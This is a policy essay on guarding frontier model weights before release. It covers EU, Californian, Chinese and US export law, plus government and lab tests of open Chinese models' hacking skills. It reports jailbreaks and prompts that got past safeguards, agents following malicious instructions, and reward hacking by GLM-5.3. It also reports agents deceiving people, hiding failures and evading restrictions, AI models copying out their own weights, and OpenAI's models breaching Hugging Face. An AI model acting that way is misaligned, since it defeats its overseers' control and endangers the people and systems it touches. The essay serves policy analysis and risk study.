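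The legislators can hardly have intended the literal reading, since they mentioned unauthorised releases and required developers to notify the Commission before training ends. The Commission's guidelines also count a model's life from the start of its main training run. But the guidelines don't bind the courts, so a developer that has not signed the Code could still argue for the literal reading.

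A developer that uses an unreleased model internally, for example to write code, may already have to protect the model's weights under the EU AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a provider also places a model on the market when it builds the model into its own AI system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk.

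### The Code's security goal

Signatories of the Code of Practice can't use the literal reading, because they promise to protect a model throughout its life. Each signatory writes a security goal, which states the attackers its defences must withstand. Two kinds are compulsory:

- outside groups comparable to about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, and who have their own attack infrastructure but no prior access to the company
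- insiders, including disgruntled staff, industrial spies who have got themselves hired, and AI models that copy out their own weights

The drafters also count accidental leaks as an insider threat, but they did not list foreign intelligence services. A signatory has to plan for those services only if, given its models' abilities, it expects them to attack. This is a serious omission, because states are the thieves most likely to defeat a company's defences.

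Samwald and colleagues set out the measures in an appendix. The signatory keeps a register of every device and place that holds the weights, and sets alerts for when they are copied to devices it doesn't manage. It encrypts the weights in storage and in transit, and where appropriate uses chips that protect them while the model is running. It checks the backgrounds of people who might get access, and runs models in isolated environments so that the models cannot copy themselves out. It can replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same objective, and can phase them in as the model becomes more capable.

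The register would make it hard for a signatory to send model files to approved researchers, as Meta did, because the company would have to account for every copy on every university's machines. Letting researchers use the model on the company's own servers would be simpler.

The drafters also suggest limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters, like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, takes up about 1.6 terabytes if each parameter needs one byte. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a thief could copy it in

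1.6 × 10¹² × 8 ÷ 10⁹ = 12,800 seconds,

or about three and a half hours. At 10 megabits per second the copy would take about 15 days, which gives security staff a reasonable chance of noticing.

### When the EU duty ends

A signatory must protect a model "until its parameters are made publicly available for download or securely deleted". The drafters did not specify who has to make them available, so if a thief posts the weights, the duty to protect that model apparently ends. The signatory may still have broken its commitment before the theft, and it must report the theft to the AI Office within five days of learning of it, even if nobody has been hurt. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The drafters count an incident as resolved once the signatory has corrected the harm "if possible" and dealt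 with the related risks, so it could close the case while copies are still circulating.

A signatory does not have to protect a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. Stealing such a model would give a thief little that a free download would not. A model that equals the best open one is not exempt.

The exemption is difficult to apply because a model can be behind on one task and ahead on another. In Amazon's comparisons, for example, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra at software engineering but did much worse at scientific computing. The software result alone would be a poor basis for calling GPT-6 Astra inferior. The safer reading is that a model counts as inferior only if it is weaker in every ability that matters for systemic risk. The Code supports this reading indirectly by asking signatories to interpret it in light of its safety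 purpose.

Each version of a model counts separately in this comparison. A company that publishes a version with reduced hacking skills must still guard an unpublished version that is better at hacking.

### California's duty to describe security

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires less. A large frontier developer's framework must describe how it approaches "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The bill sets no minimum level of security and does not specify which attackers the practices must withstand. The developer must follow the practices it describes, so the Attorney General could seek a penalty from a company that promised encryption and left the weights unencrypted. The duty covers only unreleased weights, so it ends when the developer publishes them.

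Smaller frontier developers don't need a framework, so SB 53 does not require them to guard their weights at all.

The rules on internal use apply to large developers while the weights are still private. A developer's framework must cover how it decides whether to use a model extensively inside the company, and how it manages the risk that the model evades its oversight. The Office of Emergency Services receives the resulting risk summaries in confidence. These rules also give the weights some protection, because a model that evades oversight could copy its own weights outside the company.

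Under California's law, stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury". If thieves copy a model in March and the company finds out the next day, it does not have to file an incident report with the state. If an attacker uses the copy against a hospital in September and patients die, the company has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. The law also has a 24-hour rule for critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but a theft becomes such an incident only after someone has been hurt. In this example, the authorities lose six months in which they could have warned hospitals.

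An employee could report a danger earlier. The law's whistleblower protections use a wider definition, which also includes thefts that cause property damage. Staff who work on such risks may report to the Attorney General if they reasonably believe that their employer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

### China's general laws and a proposed offence

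China has no security duty written for unreleased weights. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017 and amended with effect from January 2026, requires network operators to protect data against leaks, theft and tampering. The Data Security Law of 2021 defines data as any electronic or other record of information, which includes a file of weights. It requires whoever handles data to manage its security at every stage, and allows fines of up to 2 million yuan (about $280,000) for companies whose failings lead to a large leak.

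Neither law has a compute threshold, so the duties cover small models and apply from the first day of training. The laws also don't require a company to consider what a thief could do with the model. Once a company publishes its weights, those weights are no longer secret, although it may still hold unpublished versions.

In July 2026 Chinese officials met companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss export limits and tougher punishment for theft of AI technology, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), which relied on unnamed sources. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, said the proposal would make the theft or leak of proprietary model technology an offence under the 2015 National Security Law. *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026) reported that the Ministry of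 Commerce led the talks and that the measures might cover only future models or never take effect.

An offence of this kind would deter thieves and leakers, while the European and Californian duties put pressure on the company that holds the weights. It could also greatly affect staff at open developers, since an engineer who uploaded a model a week before the company planned to release its weights might face a national-security charge.

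Officials were probably more concerned with secrecy than safety. Cheung and Wang describe Beijing as moving towards a tiered system in which basic models are released freely and the most sensitive ones stay in China; a single leak would defeat the restriction on the sensitive models.

### One model from training to publication

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue has signed the Code and plans to publish its next model. Training starts on 1 February and uses 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 100 days, at a steady 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day. The company regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished weights. The checkpoint saved at the end of 5 February took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which is the EU's threshold, and the one saved at the end of 22 March took 10²⁶ FLOP, which is California's.

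| Date | Event | EU duty to guard the weights, under the Code | California duty to guard the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Training starts | Applies from the start | Arguably none, because a checkpoint below 10²⁶ FLOP is not yet a frontier model |
| 23 March | Checkpoints are now above 10²⁶ FLOP | Applies | Applies |
| 11 May | Training ends and the company's engineers start using the model | Applies, and the model may already count as being on the market | Applies, with risk summaries for internal use |
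| 1 June | Outside testers receive access | Applies, including to any copy the testers hold | Applies, because testing is not deployment |
| 1 July | Selected customers try a private preview through an API | Applies | Applies, although the preview counts as deployment and requires a published report |
| 15 July | Testers find that a fine-tuned copy is dangerous, and the company postpones the release | Applies | Applies |
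| 1 September | The company publishes a retrained, less dangerous version | Ends for the published version | Ends for the published version |

A theft would do the most damage between 15 July and 1 September, because the company is then holding a model it has judged too dangerous to publish. If a thief posted the July version on 20 July and the company noticed that day, it would have to report to the AI Office by 25 July. It would not have to report to California unless somebody was hurt. Under the Code, the company could then stop protecting every version weaker than the stolen one, including the one it was preparing for September.

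After publishing on 1 September, the company must still guard the July version and any checkpoint more capable than the published model until it securely deletes them. A developer that publishes everything it can might sensibly delete the rest.

If the company were Chinese, the general data and cybersecurity duties would apply on every date in the table.

### Who benefits from guarding weights

Closed developers would pay for most of this protection anyway, because secret weights are their main asset, but an open developer pays to protect weights it will release in a few months. Projects that train models in public find this hardest, since volunteers at many universities may hold copies. Such a project could avoid the security duty by publishing every checkpoint, but it would then have to assess each one separately before release.

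The drafters had large companies in mind. Their chairs and vice-chairs assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the compute threshold within a few years. Frequent attack exercises and a standing security team take up a much larger share of a fifty-person company's budget than of Google's.

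The Code exempts European developers from weight security if their models are clearly weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the burden falls mainly on companies at or near the frontier. Among these companies, an open developer has to protect its weights only until it releases them, while a closed one has to protect them until it deletes them. Guarding the weights gives the open developer time to finish its tests, and the duty is worthwhile if the developer uses that time. SB 53 does not require this, so a company can guard its weights carefully and then publish them untested.

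Open developers also have their own reason to want good security, since a hidden fault that an insider plants in a model before release goes out with every download. The Code's exemption is too broad because it frees weaker models from measures against sabotage as well as theft, and a weaker model can still have millions of users.

After a developer publishes a model's weights, neither the Code's security commitment nor SB 53's clause on unreleased weights requires it to check that the file on a hosting site still matches the one it uploaded. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face's infrastructure in July 2026. An attacker with similar access but other aims could try to replace a popular model with an altered copy.

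## What tests of published models showed, 2025 to 2026

A developer that keeps its weights secure until release has time to test the model first, and outsiders can test it once the weights are public. Most published tests of open-weight models concern hacking, partly because a computer can check whether an attack worked. There is less evidence on biological weapons, and less still on models that escape human control.

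### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers trained copies of the model to be as dangerous as possible. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them with access to a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text.

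The altered copies of gpt-oss still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High" in both fields. "High" is the level at which OpenAI's rules call for stronger safeguards before release. Gpt-oss may be slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), another open model already scored at or near its level on most of the biology tests.

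Few attackers have training tools as good as OpenAI's, so this was a demanding test. But the company graded its own model on its own scale, tested for only two kinds of danger, and could use only the techniques known in 2025. The result also depended on the model being fairly weak, so it gives no reason to think that a more capable model would be safe to publish.

### Government tests of Chinese models

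The US government tests models at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost and security. AI agents, which use tools such as email to carry out tasks, were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions when built on DeepSeek's models than on American ones. That November, CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading American models.

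CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine the results it borrowed a method from school testing, item response theory, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

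The testers estimate the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, then scale them so that a 400-point gap means ten times the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, a 460-point gap, so GPT-5.5's odds are 10^(460/400) ≈ 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

CAISI's evaluation put V4 Pro level with GPT-5, a model about eight months older. By DeepSeek's own figures, the lag was about two months. DeepSeek had chosen which benchmarks to report, while CAISI committed to its list in advance and included two non-public benchmarks, whose answers developers were unlikely to have trained on. On one of these, which tests rewriting software tools in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The evaluation measured only ability, not whether V4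 Pro would refuse harmful requests.

Tests of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published on 16 June 2026, also examined refusals. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used public jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into complying. It refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack on real software but stated no malicious purpose. The French non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its hacking or biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Wording may explain much of the difference, since security professionals also write attacks and a model has little way to identify who is asking.

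CAISI tested the downloaded weights with their refusal training intact and called its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss was much closer to what a determined attacker would do.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro because they were candidates for the strongest open model at hacking. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the models attempted 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, five times each. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released seven months earlier.

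The open models were cheaper to run. At list prices, one long attempt on the network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with the closed model, though more attempts help only if the model is capable of succeeding.

### Kimi K3, tested before its weights were public

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published the results of a joint test on 23 July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), so for a brief period officials knew what the model could do while nobody outside Moonshot had a copy.

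On ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 earned 32% of the available points and GLM-5.2 earned 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any program on the target, while the best American models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to step 28.5.

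Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result is little evidence of how the model would perform against a well-guarded bank. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

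Moonshot then published the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Neither institute had the power to stop the release. The security firm Irregular also found Kimi K3 more persistent than GLM-5.2, but the model solved none of the tasks in the firm's hardest set, according to *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

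### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks of extra safety work because the model had turned out better at hacking than planned. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had trained it to find security flaws and gave only selected security partners access during the delay. No rule required Z.ai to wait. It published the weights on 28 August.

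According to Z.ai's model card, as reported by Cornelißen (2026) in *GLM-5.3*, the ExploitBench score rose from 24.4 for GLM-5.2 to 54.4 for GLM-5.3. The first score agrees with the British and American figure of 24%, which makes the second easier to believe. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026).

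Anthropic, which sells closed models and so has an interest in the result, tested GLM-5.3 against its own restricted model, Claude Mythos. GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). GLM-5.3 lagged further behind in longer attacks. Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, a record for an open model in its tests, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical assessment.

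These scores cannot be carried over to Mistral Large 4 or Meta's open models, which other companies trained on other data.

### Biology and loss of control

The biological evidence mostly concerns whether models answer sensitive questions. GLM-5.2 answered such questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models that CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI graded whether and how fully the model answered, not whether its answers were correct. SaferAI put GLM-5.2 a few months behind leading closed models on both biology and hacking. These results are a reason for concern about a biological attack, but they do not measure how much the model would help a novice in a laboratory.

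On loss of control, Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after testers had told it not to, reaching correct answers by breaking the rules, which researchers call reward hacking. AsiaOne cites a Reuters count of at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, hid failures or tried to get round restrictions. Reuters found no evidence that any had escaped its operators, as some American companies' agents have. The official evaluations of V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 did not test for such behaviour, although loss of control is one of the four compulsory risks in the EU's Code of Practice.

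### Protection inside the weights

Z.ai said it protected GLM-5.3 by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training it to reject malicious tasks. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, quote critics who doubted that these protections would hold after release. Someone running a private copy faces only the refusal training. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated attacks. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own models with their safeguards on.

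Refusal training leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model. Filtering the training data is meant to keep it out, and the best-known experiment dates from 2025. Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing text related to biological threats. The filtered models were as good as unfiltered ones at unrelated tasks, and they resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material. By the usual formula, that much training takes

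6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP,

which one Nvidia H100 chip could do in about three and a half hours at full speed. Computing power would therefore not stop a serious attacker from going further. Collecting that much relevant text is harder, and for most would-be attackers it may be the real obstacle.

Another weakness of the filtered models was that they could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore protects better against a novice who relies on the model for the information than against someone who already has the documents and wants help applying them.

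It is harder to judge whether filtering works for hacking. Kimi K3.1 Pro still led Amazon's comparison of software engineering skills after Moonshot had cut the hacking data in its training set. A convincing test would have to include an attempt to train the missing skills back in, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

### What developers disclosed at release

OpenAI released gpt-oss with a model card that described its tests of harmful copies of the model. According to CAISI, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 without reporting any results on hacking, agents' resistance to hijacking or safeguards. CAISI's own assessment was ready three weeks after the release. GLM-5.3's card did include a section, with scores, on hacking abilities that had developed faster than expected. DeepSeek published a technical report on V4, and Moonshot published one on Kimi K3.

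California's law would not require a developer of Z.ai's size, with revenue of $105 million in 2025, to publish a summary of catastrophic risks.

### How many months behind

Testers often express the gap between open and closed models as a lag, the time since a closed model first did as well. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, the research institute Epoch AI put the average lag at three months in October 2025 and four months for January to May 2026. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) applied the same approach to hacking alone. The most recent general figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which counted the days until open models reached earlier frontier scores.

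| Measured by | Date | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| AISI | Models released January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| CAISI, on DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, on GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| NIST, on GLM-5.3, as cited by AsiaOne | September 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
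| Barry, on GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, on Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | General | 93 days |
| Raschka, on Amazon's Ergo | December 2026 | General | 177 days |

Estimates of the gap between open and closed models differ mainly because they use different benchmarks. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. This is consistent with DeepSeek's estimate of two months and the government's of eight. Private tests can overstate the gap if the tester uses an open model hosted by a company that runs it badly. CAISI avoided this by running V4 Pro on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores. For hacking, a lag of four to seven months fits most of the 2026 evidence.

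AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair systems before anyone can download a model of the same ability. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 143 days later. Z.ai's two-week delay accounted for about a tenth of that time. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos in Anthropic's test. The three months that Parliament and the Council have to object to a new EU threshold would take up more than half of a lag that long.

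Defenders also lose time between writing a fix and delivering it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes the code of its security fixes before users receive them. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could use those fixes to develop attacks on six recent Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. If a user opened a web page, the attacker could read files on the user's computer. Software makers can respond by shipping fixes sooner, which would also help against closed models.

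### The marginal-risk argument

OpenAI assessed the marginal risk of gpt-oss by comparing its biology scores with those of other open models. This comparison is sensible for a single release, since withholding a model does little good if people can already download an equally capable one.

Releases in the summer of 2026 show the difficulty of measuring marginal risk against models that are already available. The best open model's score on ExploitBench more than doubled in ten weeks, from 24% in June to 32% in July and, by Z.ai's figure, 54% at the end of August. Yet Moonshot could have described Kimi K3 as a modest step beyond GLM-5.2, and Z.ai could have compared GLM-5.3 with Kimi K3 instead of its own older model. A regulator who wanted to use marginal risk would need a baseline that stays fixed for a while, or one that excludes other AI models, as California's does.

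People also disagree about how much harm the models have done. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in the autumn of 2026 that even an open-weight Mythos in April would have been "more or less fine", because GLM-5.3 had reached that level and there was little public sign of a catastrophe more than a month after its release. In late October, companies disclosed a wave of critical security flaws. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He noted that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack; in the Firefox case, for example, the attacker still has to get people to visit the page.

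The wave of disclosures is weak evidence for either side. Defenders also use AI to look for flaws, so the count rises when they do their job well, and a disclosed flaw may not have harmed anyone. A count of successful attacks, sorted by the type of model the attackers used, would be stronger evidence, but it is hard to collect because nobody can see how private copies are used.

Saxe's main argument in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* rests on this privacy. Criminals can't readily get at a restricted model like Mythos, but a weaker model on their own machines lets them run teams of hacking agents that no company monitors. On this view, a new open model should be compared with what criminals could do unmonitored a month earlier, not with the best closed model. The hardware is fairly expensive, since GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 GB of memory according to Cornelißen, but an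 organised group can rent it.

### What openness offers in return

The clearest example of defensive use came after Hugging Face was hacked in July 2026. According to Axios, the company used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models because guardrails had stopped American frontier models from helping. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. It also offers to scan open-source projects for bugs.

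Closed models can help defenders too. The organisations that Anthropic let use Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. An open model is also available to defenders whom no company selected, such as a small firm or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program. Attackers get the same access, so which side gains more depends on who acts faster, and volunteers with little time are often slow to repair the flaws a scan finds.

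Researchers benefit more clearly, since some safety work, including part of AISI's own, needs the weights. Open weights also let governments test a model without its developer's cooperation. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, but Kimi K3's weights were not yet out when CAISI and its British partner tested it. They could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. To examine a closed model, or an open one before release, officials need the company's agreement or a legal right to access.

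Openness also makes customers less dependent on one supplier. A company that runs its own copy pays only for computing and doesn't have to worry that the developer will change or retire the model.

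## Whether American export law can reach published weights, 2025 to 2026

California's SB 53 leaves the decision to publish with the developer and does not bind most Chinese laboratories. Under the federal Export Administration Regulations (EAR), however, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can stop a transfer in advance by requiring a licence before a company sends goods, software or technology abroad. In June 2026 Commerce used this power for the first time to restrict access to an AI model. But the regulations exclude information that is already public, so it is uncertain whether officials could use them to stop an open release.

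### From monitoring to the Diffusion rule

In a July 2024 report to President Biden, another Commerce agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, advised against restricting open-weight models for the time being. It recommended that the government collect evidence of marginal risk and be ready to act if the evidence justified it.

Six months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the first American control on weights in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It reasoned that storing advanced models abroad, even in an allied country, raised the risk of theft or diversion to countries such as China. It therefore required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever the destination. Companies based in the United States and some allied countries could use an exception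 for most destinations.

The rule did not cover open-weight models. Du's *Detailed Explanation of New U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025) reports that officials judged the models' economic and social benefits to outweigh the threats. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* adds that the rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if they were above the threshold. The EU's Code of Practice later included a similar exemption from its security duties. The American cutoff would have risen with each stronger open-weight release, including Chinese ones. Since open models were a few months behind the frontier, a closed model would have needed a licence for only about that long.

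Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, but on 13 May BIS announced that it would not enforce it. The text stayed in the regulations, although many accounts call the announcement a rescission. BIS removed the text, together with the entry for model weights, on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### The letter to Anthropic

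Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while only selected security partners could use Mythos. Amazon researchers then found prompts that got past Fable's safeguards and led it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one.

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a notice that imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public rule-making. Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality,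 so it switched both models off for everyone.

Lutnick named the models themselves as the controlled item. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that Commerce had previously treated only weights or source code as controlled technology. Lutnick also treated access to a model as an export, although a customer who sends a prompt receives an answer, not a copy of the model.

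That second step is hard to defend. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares a model with object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Under the regulations, giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States is not an export, even though an engineer with enough time could work back from it to the source code.

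The government could reply that a competitor may obtain some of the technology by using the answers for distillation. It could also reply that some answers are controlled technology. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this could be true of answers containing information needed to develop or use a cyberweapon that the rules already cover. But Lutnick's letter restricted the whole model, including ordinary uses such as help with cover letters.

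Treating access as an export also creates a problem for Commerce. If answering prompts releases a model's technology, a company that sells access to everyone has arguably published that technology, and published technology is exempt from export controls.

Commerce's choice of legal authority was also odd. It applied a provision about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia to every foreigner. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of Congress asked on 18 June whether open-weight models with the same abilities remained unrestricted. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, which regularly publishes its weights. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but outsiders can repeat the test.

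On 26 June Lutnick let listed organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June he withdrew the requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter against the reported technique and promised the government early access to future models. Legion Legaltech, a customer, had sued on 23 June. The withdrawal did not settle whether access to a model counts as an export.

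The objections about access do not apply to weights, because whoever downloads them receives the technology itself. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export control. Commerce would therefore have a stronger case if it sent such a letter to an American developer about to publish a model, provided the letter arrived before the upload.

### Why published weights are exempt

After the upload, the exemption follows in four steps:

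1. BIS can require licences only for items that are "subject to the EAR".
2. Unclassified technology or software stops being subject to them once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on an open website is enough, as SLAC's *Publicly Available* explains.
3. Anyone can download DeepSeek-V4-Pro from Hugging Face, and its MIT licence lets them pass it on. Its weights are therefore published.
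4. No licence requirement can then apply, whatever the destination or the user. An "is informed" letter would not help, because the provision that Lutnick used also covers only items subject to the EAR.

The result is perverse from a security point of view. Commerce feared that foreign military intelligence agencies might get past Fable's filters, but those agencies can download an open model without filters. The exemption is meant to keep officials from requiring licenses for books, lectures and scientific papers.

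Under American export law, an open-weight model whose licence forbids redistribution might still be controlled even if millions of people have it, because the licence restricts "further dissemination". Meta also had not published LLaMA's weights in the law's sense when it sent them to approved researchers in 2023.

BIS has also made exceptions before, and eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* sets out two. One concerns encryption software. The other, in force since 2020, keeps files for making guns on 3D printers under export control even after someone has posted them online. BIS could write a similar exception for the weights of very capable models without waiting for Congress.

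### Control before the upload

If the Commerce Department sends an American company a letter naming a model's weights before the company publishes them, the exemption for published weights does not yet apply. The company would need a licence to send the weights to a foreign laboratory or let its own foreign engineers handle them.

It is less clear whether the company could still publish on Friday. It could argue that it needs no licence because the upload itself makes the weights public. Older official guidance in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001) supports this argument. Under that guidance, scientists needed no licence to send a paper to a foreign journal, because the rules did not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". But the guidance is 25 years old and concerned research papers, so Commerce might not extend it to a model that can write attack code.

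In practice the company would probably wait. Anthropic had good legal arguments in June and still switched off its models within hours. A letter could therefore delay an American open release, at least until a court ruled. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's notification procedure can delay a release.

Such a letter could also obstruct safety work. Foreign staff could not help fix the model, Rozenshtein warns, and the UK's AI Security Institute would need a licence to receive the weights for testing. Just Security adds that controls on open models do little about misuse inside the United States.

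The larger limit is that Moonshot trains Kimi in China and publishes it from there, so Commerce has no American export to license. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls work only at the right chokepoints.

The chokepoint that BIS chose in November 2026 was computing power. Under Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a foreign data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 scores about 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so the limit corresponds to about 750 of them. At full speed they would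 reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in

10²⁵ ÷ (750 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about five months, and chips rarely run at full speed. The rule can therefore slow the training of the next Chinese open model. It does nothing about the models that Chinese companies have already published.

### The debate over Chinese open models

In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of AI technology from China. The idea returned in July 2026, after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of American models, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List were possible responses. It also cites Dean Ball, an OpenAI strategist, who doubted that distillation could explain Kimi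 K3's performance. His doubt is more credible because OpenAI competes with Moonshot.

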